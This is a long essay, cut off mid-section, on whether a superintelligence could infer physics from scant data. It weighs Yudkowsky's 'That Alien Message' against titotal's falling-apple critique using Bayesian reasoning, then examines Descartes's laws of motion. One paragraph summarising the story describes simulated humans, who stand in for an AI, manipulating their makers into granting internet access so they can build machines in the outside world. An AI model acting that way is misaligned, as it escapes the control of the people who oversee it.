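# Deductive certainty and probable inference in arguments about whether an AI could infer physics

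## Two ways for a theory built by reasoning to fail

Physicists have found most laws of nature with the help of experiment and measurement, but many thinkers have tried to reach such laws mainly by reasoning. Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that a superintelligence, a machine that reasons far better than any human, could infer the laws of physics from very little data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who founded the web forum LessWrong, gave the best-known version of this claim in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), in which a few webcam frames of a falling apple are enough for a superintelligence to consider Einstein's general relativity as a hypothesis. Critics such as titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, reply that no amount of intelligence makes up for missing observations. Other critics cite René Descartes in the 17th century and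 the astronomer Arthur Eddington in the 20th, who both tried to reason their way to physics and got much of it wrong.

An anonymous biologist makes the historical argument most plainly, though the source is weak, an archived forum thread titled *LessWrong against scientific rationality*. The biologist complained that LessWrong writers blame past failures on a lack of intelligence, when the failures really show that "reasoning from first principles is a flawed way to understand the universe". This complaint conflates two faults, being surer than the argument allows and holding false hypotheses. A machine that gave its beliefs probabilities that fit the evidence would avoid overconfidence, but its hypotheses could still all be false.

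### Deduction and probabilistic induction

Deduction is inference in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Archimedes' principle of buoyancy is a good example from physics, and Richard Johns sets out the argument for it in *Examples of Rationalism in Physics* (2022). Any chunk of water in a still tank has weight but does not sink, so the water around it must push it upward with a force equal to its weight. If a stone of exactly the same shape took the chunk's place, the surrounding water would be unchanged and would push just as hard. The upward force on any submerged body therefore equals the weight of the water it displaces.

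A reader can follow this argument without weighing anything, but it assumes that undisturbed water comes to rest and that the push on a body depends only on the water around it. *ai and the structure of reasoning* (2023) notes that deduction guarantees its results only if the earlier knowledge and the rules of inference are correct. In mathematics this condition causes little trouble, because mathematicians choose their own axioms. The pseudonymous blogger chaotropy observes in *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling* that the physical world comes with no such rulebook. Physicists have to find out whether their premises hold.

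In probabilistic induction, evidence makes a conclusion more or less probable but does not guarantee it. In 1818 the French engineer Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a prize competition. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who thought light was made of particles, worked out that if Fresnel were right, the shadow of a small round obstacle should have a bright spot at its centre, which seemed absurd. Waves passing the rim would all travel the same distance to that point and arrive in step. François Arago then did the experiment and saw the spot. Very careful measurements also show faint rings around it, according to Big Think.

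Poisson deduced the bright spot from the wave theory, but observing the spot could not prove the theory, because some other theory might also predict it. Arago's observation made the wave theory far more probable, though it could still be partly wrong. Fresnel had in fact wrongly assumed that light waves travel through an ether, which does not exist.

In ordinary usage, "deduce" can also refer to probable inference. Newton, as Johns remarks, wanted to "deduce" his theories from observation, and titotal writes that scientists "painstakingly deduced" the laws of physics by isolating one variable at a time. Both are describing probabilistic induction. This loose usage causes some confusion in the argument about AI, because a reader who takes "deduce" strictly will think the writer is claiming certainty when the writer may have meant a good guess.

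### Bayes' rule and bits of evidence

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The probability that a reasoner gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The rule is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 1818 gives the wave theory a 10% chance and the particle theory 90%, or odds of 1 to 9. Arago has a 90% chance of seeing a spot if light is a wave, allowing for a botched experiment, and a 1% chance if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 90. When the spot appears, the odds are multiplied by 90 to become 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, and the probability of the wave theory rises to about 91%. If no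 spot had appeared, it would have fallen to about 1%.

A Bayesian needs priors, and the old principles of reason can supply some of them. Johns lists several that physicists have relied on: every event has a cause, a symmetrical cause has symmetrical effects, and a body feels forces only from its immediate surroundings. A Bayesian can give such principles high priors and let evidence correct them. Newton's gravity violated the last principle by acting across empty space, yet it accounted very well for the planets. General relativity later restored the principle. Anyone who had given it a probability of exactly 1 would have had to give Newton's theory a probability of 0, which no evidence could have raised, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The hypotheses to which a reasoner gives a probability above zero make up the hypothesis space, and no evidence can add a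 hypothesis to it.

Statisticians often count evidence in bits. One bit doubles the odds, two bits quadruple them, and ten bits multiply them by 1,024. Bits from independent pieces of evidence can be added together. In the invented example, Arago's spot had a ratio of 90, which is about six and a half bits.

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky states that, in theory, each additional binary digit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the probability still spread over the remaining hypotheses. (A very surprising digit can eliminate more, but such digits are rare.) At that limit, twenty digits would single out one hypothesis from about a million equally probable ones, and one uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds more than seven million digits, which helps explain why a proponent thinks a little data might reveal a lot. How much data reveal in practice depends on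 their content. Yudkowsky grants that repeated data add nothing, and a digit with no correlation to some quantity carries no information about it. titotal makes the same point with a 400-megapixel camera in a pitch-black room with its lens cap on, which would reveal hardly more than a toy camera.

### The certainty charge and the content charge

The certainty charge is that a thinker claimed more certainty than the argument justified. The content charge is that the thinker's hypotheses were false, however firmly the thinker held them. Either charge can be true without the other.

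Newton argued from astronomical observations that the gravitational attraction between two bodies falls off with the square of the distance. On Johns's reading, Immanuel Kant held that this law could be known a priori, without appeal to experience. The argument is that a point's influence spreads evenly over larger and larger spheres, and the area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so the influence must weaken in the same proportion. The law is correct as far as an astronomer of Kant's century could measure, but the argument does not establish it, because it also needs the premise that none of the influence is lost as it spreads. The force that binds protons to neutrons also spreads from its source into three-dimensional space, yet it weakens much faster than the inverse square.

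Galileo's argument about falling bodies has a similar gap. Aristotle had taught that heavy bodies naturally fall faster than light ones. Galileo replied that if a stone that falls at speed four is tied to one that falls at speed eight, the slower should hold the faster back, so the pair should fall at less than eight. Yet the pair is heavier than either stone, so by Aristotle's rule it should fall at more than eight. The contradiction relies on a claim about the world as well as on logic, because it assumes that joined bodies settle on a speed in between. In air that assumption can be false. Two raindrops that merge fall faster than either did before, because of the way air resists them. Galileo's conclusion holds where resistance is negligible, and it takes experience to know where that is.

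An 18th-century dispute about the shape of the earth shows how the content charge can apply alone. Newton had predicted that the earth's rotation would flatten it at the poles. The astronomer Cassini had measured it as elongated, and followers of Descartes used the measurement against Newton. Someone in 1735 who trusted Cassini moderately might have given the elongated earth a probability of 75%. The hypothesis was false, but that confidence was not unreasonable given the measurement. In 1736 the French mathematician Pierre Louis Maupertuis went to Lapland to measure the curvature there, and his result supported Newton. If that result was, say, twenty times as probable on a flattened earth, the odds for the elongated one fell from 3 to 1 to 3 to 20, or about 13%. A tentative believer would have been wrong for a while and then changed sides. The mistaken belief in this case came from a measurement,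 and the theory it seemed to refute was right.

Critics sometimes accuse people of a certainty they never claimed. In 2015 the blogger Topher Hallquist wrote that Yudkowsky was sure cryonics would work. Cryonics is the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015) that, in a survey of LessWrong readers, those who had signed up for cryonics gave it a 12% chance of success on average. They thought a small chance was worth the money. If cryonics never works, the hypothesis that it would work will have been false, but it will still be wrong to say that these people were certain of it.

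The survey does not settle what Yudkowsky personally believed, and Alexander admits to having no accurate picture of that. Alexander also finds Yudkowsky overconfident much of the time, and reports Yudkowsky's defence that someone who understands confidence as probability keeps track of the uncertainty privately and need not worry much about displaying it. A writer's tone may therefore be a poor guide to how confident the writer is.

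### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the claims come true, so that about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability are true. Discrimination is the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones, and a calibrated forecaster can lack it entirely.

Suppose there are ten rival systems of physics and exactly one is true. Anna gives each a 10% probability. She is perfectly calibrated, because one of the ten is true, but she has no idea which one.

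Boris gives the true system a probability of 90% and divides the remaining 10% among the other nine, at about 1.1% each. One puzzle is too few to judge his calibration, so suppose he faces a hundred like it. If the system he favours is true in ninety of them, his 90% was accurate. His 1.1% was accurate too, because the other ten true systems are among the 900 he thought unlikely. Boris is as well calibrated as Anna and knows much more. If each system recommended a different design for some instrument, and only the true system's design worked, Boris would build a working instrument nine times in ten, and Anna would build one only one time in ten.

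Clara picks a favourite by a chain of reasoning that does no better than a lottery, and announces it at 99%. One favourite in ten proves true, so the charge that she is too certain is fully justified. If she accepts it and lowers her figure to match her record, she ends up at 10% for everything, where Anna began. If Boris had been the one announcing 99%, the same correction would have brought him down to 90%, which is still very useful. **Admitting uncertainty improves calibration but not discrimination**, so how useful an overconfident thinker would be after becoming tentative depends on how well they discriminated to begin with.

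To reach a 90% belief in the true system, Anna must move her odds on it from 1 to 9 up to 9 to 1, a factor of 81, which takes about 6.3 bits of evidence. Clara at her most confident, with 99% on a false system and the rest spread evenly over the others, would need about 13 bits, roughly twice as many. Avoiding overconfidence in a false theory therefore reduces the evidence a Bayesian needs, but doesn't provide any of it.

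Proponents of the AI claim expect priors that favor simple laws to help distinguish between theories when the data can't. Their ideal is Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out. It considers every computable hypothesis, gives more starting weight to those with shorter programs, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Each extra binary digit in a program halves its starting weight, so simple laws start with an advantage. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction as an upper limit to argue that even a civilization of brilliant physicists would infer far less than the data allow.

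### Rationalist physics and the LessWrong community

The word "rationalist" has added to the confusion because it names two groups three centuries apart. Rationalist physics, whose central figure is Descartes, tries to derive laws of nature mainly from principles of reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Physics*, Descartes meant to start from "clear and distinct" knowledge of very general matters, such as the nature of material substance, and derive particular laws from it. In a 1638 letter, he complained that Galileo had explained a few particular effects without considering first causes, and so had "built without foundations". *Rationalism versus empiricism*, from the podcast Opinionated History of Mathematics, says the same outlook led Kepler to search for divine design in the universe and Descartes to try to reduce all mechanics to bodies in contact.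 Newton, as an empiricist, was content to leave the cause of gravity unexplained.

These rationalists also valued observation. Scott Alexander, in *Why I Am Not Rene Descartes* (2014), points out that Descartes was a keen experimenter who cut open living dogs to feel how the heart contracts, and that Leibniz, another rationalist, contributed to geology and medicine and called for an international store of scientific findings. They were rationalists because of what they thought reason could supply before experience.

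The LessWrong community also calls itself rationalist. Alexander says the two movements "share a name, nothing more", which goes a little too far. Their methods are very different. Descartes searched for indubitable foundations, while a founding text of the LessWrong community lists empiricism among its virtues, and members bet on their beliefs and log predictions to check their calibration. But the same essay ends by asserting that a superintelligence could envision the entire universe from a grain of sand. A grain of sand is evidence, so this is not a claim to know physics before all experience. It does share Descartes' great trust in how much reasoning can derive from a small starting point, and that trust is the target of the historical argument. "LessWrong writers" is the better name for the modern group because it keeps the two apart.

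### Four questions for each case

Neither a list of failures nor a list of successes can show whether the attack succeeds, because neither is a random sample. Johns collected arguments to show students how rationalist reasoning works, and critics of AI forecasts remember the embarrassing failures. It is more useful to examine each case separately and ask the same four questions about it.

Four questions help to show whether a theory failed because the thinker was overconfident or because the hypotheses or evidence were inadequate. The first is what the thinker claimed, since the same equation can be offered as a consequence of God's nature or as a guess worth testing. The second is how firmly the thinker held the claim. Tone is a poor guide to this, as the cryonics dispute showed, and better evidence comes from explicit statements about certainty and from how the thinker responded to contrary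 observations. The third is what evidence was within reach at the time. A theorist of 1640 isn't to blame for missing a measurement that needed the instruments of 1900, but may be to blame for missing a test that anyone could have done in an afternoon with two pendulums. The fourth is what someone with the same evidence would have concluded if they had held the same hypotheses tentatively. If that person would have found the truth, overconfidence did the harm. If they would have ended up where Anna did, or with most of the probability on a false system, the problem was in the hypotheses or the evidence, and a machine that reasoned from the same starting point would have had the same problem.

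## The falling apple: what was claimed and what was refuted

The argument about AI grew out of a piece of fiction, to which the four questions also apply. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagines an Earth where the average person would score 140 on today's IQ tests and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. The brightenings and dimmings form a string of binary digits, which stops after a month and a half and 4,194,304 digits. The digits make a picture of 512 by 256 cells. Years later, two theories survive: that the picture is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or that it is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules.

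A second picture arrives ten years after the first. It fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like what the automaton would have produced. The third picture shows how the movements speed up or slow down, and physicists have to revise their equations heavily. The fourth adds almost nothing. Humanity concludes that it lives in a simulation run by slow and not very intelligent beings, persuades them to give it internet access, and uses it to have tiny machines built in their world. From first contact onward, these events take half a billion years on Earth and three days outside the simulation. The humans in the story represent an AI and the aliens its makers.

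### What Yudkowsky claimed

The claim about the apple is the story's moral, and it comes in the middle. Yudkowsky writes that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. (General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time.) It would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's mechanics, but still "a hypothesis under direct consideration". The superintelligence "might guess it" from the first frame, if that frame also showed a bent blade of grass.

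The imagined reasoner holds relativity only tentatively, so the charge of certainty doesn't apply to it. Yudkowsky, however, says without hedging that a superintelligence "would" get this far by the third frame, though only that it "might" from the first. Elsewhere in the story Yudkowsky does hedge, offering to bet that no mind will ever come close to using its sensory data efficiently, but "not at very extreme odds".

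"Direct consideration" doesn't imply any particular probability. A machine with enough memory could be considering a hypothesis that it gives one chance in ten, or one in a trillion. For Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computable hypothesis, the claim would be trivially true before the first frame, provided that relativity is computable. The claim is informative only if the machine can't examine every hypothesis and has selected relativity as one worth examining.

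Yudkowsky's essay *Changing the Definition of Science* (2008) supports this tentative reading. In it, the superintelligence sees that the apple's distance grows as the square of the time, invents calculus and generalizes to Newton's laws. It then notices that Newton's gravity acts across empty space, looks for a theory in which influences travel from place to place, supposes that there is a maximum speed, and ends by considering that relativity "might be worth testing", which implies that it doesn't yet regard relativity as settled. Yet Yudkowsky offers these steps as an extreme case of reaching "correct conclusions" from far less data than a human scientist needs, which claims more than finding candidate theories. One step also has a gap, because a single falling apple doesn't lead to a force between distant bodies, and without such a force the reasoner has no action at a distance to object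 to.

The third frame matters because two frames can show only a speed, while a third can show that the speed has changed. Three uncompressed frames hold about 22 million binary digits, and the story's limit is that each digit can be expected, at most, to halve the remaining probability. In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky puts the length of the laws of physics at 500 binary digits, "or whatever" their true length is, which makes the figure a placeholder. If that figure is right, the frames hold about 44,000 times as many digits as the laws. The limit therefore doesn't rule out the claim, but it doesn't support it either, because it is only a maximum and most of those 22 million digits may have nothing to do with gravity.

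### How titotal read the passage

titotal's April 2023 reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, argues against a particular interpretation of the claim. On this interpretation, a superintelligence that saw three frames of an apple, with no other information, would give a high probability to Newtonian mechanics, including the inverse-square law of gravity. After one frame of an apple and one of grass, it would give a "decently high likelihood" to general relativity.

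titotal admits that the passage can be read more modestly, as saying only that the machine would invent the equations while playing with mathematics. Two phrases count against that in titotal's view, "dominant hypothesis" and "under active consideration", which suggest "deductions" as opposed to mere inventions. (Yudkowsky's phrase is "direct consideration".) A monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's law without having deduced it, and what matters to titotal is whether the machine could use what it learned from the frames to achieve anything.

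This is the loose sense of "deduce". titotal is attacking a claim of high probability, and neither side thinks three frames could prove a law. But there is a wide gap between "decently high" and "under consideration". One commenter on the post pointed out that even "dominant hypothesis" is ambiguous. It could mean a hypothesis with a probability above one half, or one that is more probable than any rival, whose probability could be very small if the machine considers thousands of rivals.

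titotal concedes a good deal about what a few frames would reveal, assuming that the machine can work out how the digits encode a picture. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the patches of colour near its centre shift further than those near its edges. Some patches disappear round one side and new ones appear on the other, while nothing of the kind happens in the background. That is enough to suggest a solid object moving in three dimensions. A third frame brings in acceleration. After that the returns diminish quickly, and titotal asks what frame 21 could add to the first 20. Yudkowsky's story has the same pattern, since the fourth picture teaches the physicists almost nothing.

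### What three frames can measure

A webcam records the falling apple at 30 frames a second. If the apple starts from rest at the first frame, it falls about 0.5 cm by the second frame and another 1.6 cm by the third. Gravity causes the difference between these two distances, about 1.1 cm. For any starting speed, this difference equals *g*, the acceleration of falling bodies, multiplied by the square of the time between frames.

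Suppose the machine can locate the apple to within 1 mm, which is about half a pixel if the picture covers a metre from top to bottom. The difference combines three positions and counts the middle one twice, so its error is the square root of 1 + 4 + 1, or about 2.4 mm. That gives *g* to within roughly 20%. But the machine has no ruler or clock, so it measures *g* in apple-widths per frame squared.

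The hypothesis that the apple keeps a steady speed predicts a difference of zero, and the observed 1.1 cm is about four and a half standard errors away. A rival hypothesis that predicted the true value exactly would be favored by a likelihood ratio of about 20,000 to 1, or 14 bits of evidence. The evidence for a rival that left the size of the acceleration open would be weaker, because its probability would be spread over many possible values. So out of 22 million digits, the apple's motion provides at most about 14 bits of evidence on whether the apple accelerates.

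Three frames are too few to test whether the acceleration is constant, because any three positions fit some constant acceleration exactly. The first check would come from a fourth frame. The three frames can't reveal much about the air either, because air resistance on an apple over that time is less than a thousandth of its weight, and the measurement is uncertain by a fifth. A commenter on the story thought that a video of a falling rock would reveal the density of the atmosphere through small departures from the square law.

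The case for inferring relativity is far weaker. For a fall of a metre near the earth's surface, its prediction differs from Newton's by about one part in 10^16. For a difference of 1.1 cm, that is about 10^-18 metres, less than a thousandth of the width of a proton. The likelihood ratio between the two theories equals 1 to about fifteen decimal places. If errors were independent from one set of three frames to the next, a webcam would have to record for about 10^22 years, a trillion times the age of the universe, to average them away. Even then, a minute adjustment to the value of *g*, which neither theory fixes in advance, would absorb the discrepancy. **After three frames, the posterior odds between Newton and Einstein are the same as the prior odds**, however intelligent the machine.

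### Arguments that defeat only a claim of certainty

titotal repeats that infinitely many possible worlds remain after any number of frames. This rules out deduction in the strict sense, but a Bayesian can live with it. It is possible to give the first hypothesis a probability of one half, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, and the total over an infinite list is 1. The number of rivals matters much less than how the probability is divided among them.

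The best-known argument in the post relies on a trick. titotal asks readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of grass and consider how a superintelligence might derive relativity from them, and later reveals that neither is a photograph. The apple comes from a computer-generated video and the grass from a project in the animation program Blender, and neither piece of software includes Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity. titotal concludes that nobody could derive relativity from these pictures.

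Because somebody could have drawn the picture of the apple, it can't guarantee a law of nature, but a tentative reasoner can still draw probable inferences from it. Such a reasoner would give some probability to the hypothesis that the picture was drawn and divide the rest among worlds with cameras in them. If the drawing hypothesis took as much as 90%, the probability of every law that depends on a real camera would fall by a factor of ten, or a little over three bits. That is a meaningful reduction, but it wouldn't rule out a hypothesis.

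titotal also argues that the programmers of a simulated world would put in only the simplest physics that served their purpose, and would hardly waste computing time on relativity. This argument does reach a probabilistic claim, because it shifts the priors. It met the reply that software able to draw a convincing apple is much more complicated than the laws of physics, so a preference for simple explanations needn't favour the simulation.

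### Arguments that also reach a probabilistic claim

Newton's law implies that two apples pull on each other. titotal observes that nobody would see two falling apples draw together in a video, and counts this as evidence against Newtonian gravity. The post gives the acceleration of two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart as 2 × 10^-12 metres per second squared. The correct figure is about 2.7 × 10^-11, more than ten times as large. titotal seems to have taken the force in newtons as the acceleration without dividing by the mass. Each apple would move about 13 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in ten seconds, compared with the post's figure of one. Left alone in a vacuum, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, compared with the post's figure of five days.

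The conclusion still holds. Thirteen ångströms is less than a millionth of a pixel, and titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, billions of times the force of the attraction. Averaging over many videos might not help, because two apples side by side change the airflow around them, which may push them together.

titotal is right that the failure to see a pull between the apples counts against Newton's law, but it counts very little. A reasoner who doesn't know the strength of gravity has to spread the prior over many possible strengths, and three frames of two apples would rule out only those tens of billions of times greater than the real one. If half of the prior lay on those strengths, the theory would lose one bit. The larger problem for Newton's law is that nothing in the frames supports it.

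Webcam footage also could not show how gravity varies with distance, because the variation over a one-metre fall is too small for any webcam to distinguish from a constant force. Newton's force weakens with the square of the distance from the earth's centre, which makes *g* about three parts in ten million smaller at the top of the fall than at the bottom. If the force weakened with the cube, the difference would be nearly five parts in ten million. A commenter defended the inverse square as the natural choice in three-dimensional space, using the spreading argument that Johns credits to Kant. titotal agreed that it was worth considering as a hypothesis, and asked what evidence showed that gravity varies with distance at all.

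The fall itself also has rival explanations. The camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or attract objects through some hidden property like electric charge. Or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in view, with its centre millions of times further away. According to titotal, Ockham's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, "is not kind to such a theory".

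These rival explanations don't all weaken Yudkowsky's claim equally. Solomonoff's version of the razor penalizes long descriptions, not large objects, and a number like 10^25 takes few digits to write. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Complexity and Intelligence*, where describing an entire universe by a short set of laws takes less information than picking out one planet in it. The hidden charge would fit poorly with titotal's own video of two apples, because unequal apples would fall together only if their charges were exactly proportional to their masses. The spaceship supports Yudkowsky's case. In general relativity, a small room at rest on the ground and a small room in an accelerating rocket are indistinguishable, and Einstein started from that equivalence, so a machine that took the spaceship seriously would have one of the main clues to the theory.

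The objection that a constant downward force could explain the motion is harder to answer. That explanation fits the frames as well as Newton's law of gravitation does, and it is shorter. After three frames, the leading explanation would probably be that things accelerate downwards at a fixed rate, rather than Newton's or Einstein's theory.

The blade of grass reveals even less. According to titotal, the machine wouldn't know the grass's density, its mass, or the internal structure that keeps it upright. These unknowns matter because the shape of a uniform blade drooping under its own weight depends on a single number, which combines its weight per centimetre, length and stiffness. A photograph could reveal that number but not the strength of gravity, because stiff grass in strong gravity can droop exactly like limp grass in weak gravity.

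Physicists avoid such problems by isolating one variable at a time. To measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal notes that nobody does an experiment like that by accident. A commenter on Yudkowsky's story had written that one has to drop a rock and compare it with a rock that nobody dropped. The evidence that distinguished Einstein's theory from Newton's came from astronomy, in the slow turning of Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the sun, and a webcam video of an apple shows neither.

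### Whether relativity is simpler than Newton's theory

Since the three frames of the apple can't distinguish between the two theories, only their priors can, and commenters on titotal's post discussed which theory is simpler. If relativity takes ten more bits to specify than Newton's theory, a Solomonoff prior makes it about a thousand times less probable, and with fifty more bits, about 10^15 times less probable. If relativity is shorter, it starts out more probable.

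One commenter argued that titotal had assumed Newton's theory was the default. The commenter said that a falling apple fits both Newton's theory and general relativity, and that relativity might look about as simple, or simpler, to a mind used to curved geometry. titotal found that very hard to believe, because Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write and anyone who had to program a falling apple would choose Newton's law over relativity, and a constant force over either.

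The commenter replied that titotal was confusing two priors. A speed prior favours hypotheses that are quick to compute, and a simplicity prior favours hypotheses that are short to state. Physicists regard the theory of the force inside atomic nuclei as very elegant because its equation is short, although nobody knows how to solve that equation by computer in every case. The equation of general relativity is short as well:

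Rμν − ½Rgμν + Λgμν = κTμν

The left side of the equation describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy in them. titotal answered that the expression "gets ugly fast" once the symbols are written out in full. The commenter suspected that the comparison was unfair because it counts every symbol needed to define curved space but none of those needed to define flat space.

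Both have a point, and they disagree partly about what the machine already knows. A theory's length depends on the language it is written in, and for two theories this close in length, the choice of language could decide which is shorter. Computing speed matters in titotal's simulated world, where a programmer has to pay for the computing, but it is irrelevant to whether the real universe obeys a law.

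titotal and the commenter ended closer to agreement. titotal accepted that relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew, above all the laws of electricity and magnetism and the evidence that light always travels at the same speed. Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Speed* similarly says that Einstein inferred what a new law would have to be like from the other laws of physics, which a machine with three frames does not have. The commenter agreed that relativity is much more natural to someone who already has strong evidence for the special theory, and declined to defend the claim about three frames.

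Another commenter defended the weaker idea that good objections to Newton don't require much data. Leibniz disliked absolute space, and one can put his complaint in Bayesian terms. If every object has an absolute position, a full description of the universe must include the location of the whole universe, and that extra information doesn't help predict anything. Einstein objected to older theories on similar grounds. Such objections might lead a reasoner to look for a better theory than Newton's, but Leibniz never arrived at relativity, and he already had Newton's finished system to criticize.

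### From laws to pixels

To predict pixels from a law of physics, one must also assume that there is a camera, that it points at an apple, and that the apple is near the surface of a planet. Commenters called these assumptions bridge rules. One argued that they would take far more digits to specify than the laws themselves, and that this would distort the result. The commenter's example was AIXI, a theoretical agent that relies on Solomonoff induction and penalises each digit equally, whether it specifies a law or a bridge rule. The commenter guessed that such an agent would mostly favour hypotheses whose laws are more complex than Newton's but easier to connect to the picture.

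An opponent thought that relativity and quantum theory together would fit into less than a kilobyte, and guessed that the bridge rules might take a megabyte. He or she considered a gigabyte of video a plausible amount for an ideal reasoner. A megabyte is about 8 million bits, more than a third of the raw contents of three frames. There is less to explain in the frames than their raw size suggests, since most of the background is the same in all three. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky acknowledges that picking out the earth within the universe takes vastly more information than stating the laws. A reasoner with a webcam would need only enough of a description of the earth to predict the picture, but nobody in the discussion worked out how much that is.

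An apple takes 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, which a webcam captures in about thirteen frames. Stating which of 480 rows the apple occupies takes about nine binary digits per frame. A law of constant acceleration can replace that list, but it needs a starting position, a starting speed and an acceleration, which together take about as many digits as three positions. The law therefore saves nothing over three frames and at most about 90 digits over the whole fall, fewer than the 500 needed to state fundamental physics.

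A deeper theory justifies its added complexity only if it simplifies the description of the rest of the picture. One commenter argued that a purely Newtonian world couldn't contain apples or grass, because living matter depends on chemistry, and chemistry depends on quantum physics. If so, a search for simple laws that give rise to life would favour something like real physics from the start. titotal's rendered apple is a fair reply to the claim that apples are impossible without quantum theory, but a program that draws one apple has to specify its shape and colouring, which physics would produce along with everything else.

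In the comments on Yudkowsky's story, someone who claimed only an undergraduate's knowledge sketched a longer route. The blue of the sky and the white of clouds give hints about how small particles scatter light. Guessing that there is a force between charges, along with a few symmetries, leads to magnetism and special relativity, and from there one might get to quantum theory and gravity. Physicists have taken every step on this route, and the commenter knew in advance where it was supposed to end. The route also needs better colour information than a webcam provides. A webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue, and titotal objected that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from three numbers when they don't even know which frequencies the filters let through. The commenter who had raised the apple's spectrum accepted that the problem is much harder without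 that spectrum.

### What survives on each side

titotal has refuted the claim that three frames would make relativity probable, or would make Newton's law of gravity probable. The frames can't tell the two apart, and can't distinguish either from a constant downward force. These results don't depend on how clever the observer is, so they hold for a calibrated Bayesian as much as for someone who demands proof. They also leave Yudkowsky's sentence standing in its most literal sense, because a hypothesis can be under consideration without any evidence that favours it over its rivals.

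The frames are evidence against worlds quite unlike ours. They make it much more likely that there are solid objects in three dimensions that move smoothly and accelerate, and much less likely that the digits are noise or the output of some arbitrary grid. This raises the probability of Newton's theory and Einstein's by the same factor. A machine that had already explored curved geometry and preferred local laws might then find relativity among the remaining candidates, but this would be due to its mathematics and priors. Nobody in either discussion has shown that a machine searching without knowing the answer would pick out relativity from the other theories that fit.

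Having a theory on the list is somewhat useful by titotal's test, but only if the machine can act on it. If relativity starts fifty digits behind Newton's theory, it needs fifty bits of evidence to become equally probable, and the machine would at least know to look for that evidence in the orbit of Mercury. One commenter on titotal's post gave astronomy as an example of how much can be inferred from limited data, since astronomers detect planets around other stars from a slight periodic dimming. titotal answered that astronomers can infer so much from so little because centuries of experiments on earth have already supplied the physics. A real AI would have that physics too, and titotal grants that it would be far less constrained than a system with only three frames.

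## Descartes: collision rules, vortices and degrees of certainty

Descartes wanted to derive the most general laws of motion from the nature of God and to use observation mainly to settle the details, whereas the machine in Yudkowsky's story has a few frames of video to work from. He set this out in *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), which Jonathan Bennett put into modern English in 2008. Descartes starts from the existence of his own mind and of a perfect God, argues that matter is nothing but extension in space, and goes on to the laws of motion, the solar system and the earth.

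### From God's constancy to three laws

Descartes reasoned that a perfect God never changes, in himself or in how he acts, and so must have preserved exactly the amount of motion he gave matter at the creation. Descartes measured a body's motion by multiplying its size by its speed, so a body twice as large as another and half as fast has the same amount of motion.

He drew three laws from the same premise. Under the first, a body stays in its present state, moving or at rest, until something outside it intervenes. Under the second, a moving body tends to continue in a straight line, because God preserves its motion as it is at each instant, regardless of how it was moving a moment earlier. Under the third, which covers collisions, a body that meets a stronger one turns aside and keeps all its motion, and a body that meets a weaker one pushes it along and loses as much motion as it gives.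 Descartes also appealed to experience, such as the way a stone flies off in a straight line when it leaves a sling.

Newton later combined the first two laws in his own first law of motion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Galileo had come close to the first law, but he took circular motion along the earth's surface to be natural and had no conception of straight-line inertia, according to Gary Hatfield's chapter *The new science*. So an argument from theology helped Descartes reach the straight-line part of the law, which Galileo had missed despite being a great experimenter.

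Descartes's argument is weakest in its choice of the quantity that God preserves. He chose size times speed, which ignores direction. Collisions actually conserve momentum, which is mass times velocity and counts direction, so that equal and opposite motions cancel. A changeless God could just as well have preserved momentum, or energy, or all three if the mathematics allowed it, so even a reader who grants that God is changeless has no reason to prefer Descartes's quantity.

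### Rule four

The third law does not determine how much motion a body loses in a collision. Descartes added seven rules for two perfectly hard bodies that meet on a straight line with nothing else near them. *The new science* notes that the rules do not strictly follow from the three laws. They also need the principle that the stronger of two opposed powers always prevails.

According to Descartes's fourth rule, a moving body can never move a larger body at rest, whatever its speed. Suppose a ball of mass 1 moving at speed 3 hits a resting ball of mass 2. (Descartes had no concept of mass, but for balls of the same material it is proportional to size.) In an elastic collision, where no kinetic energy is lost, the larger ball would move off at speed 2 and the smaller one would rebound at speed 1, whereas under Descartes's rule the larger ball would stay at rest.

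| | Small ball | Large ball | Size × speed | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 forward | at rest | 3 | 3 forward |
| After, by rule four | 3 backward | at rest | 3 | 3 backward |
| After, if elastic | 1 backward | 2 forward | 5 | 3 forward |

Rule four preserves size times speed, the quantity Descartes thought constant. It also happens to preserve energy, but it reverses the momentum. In the elastic collision, size times speed rises from 3 to 5.

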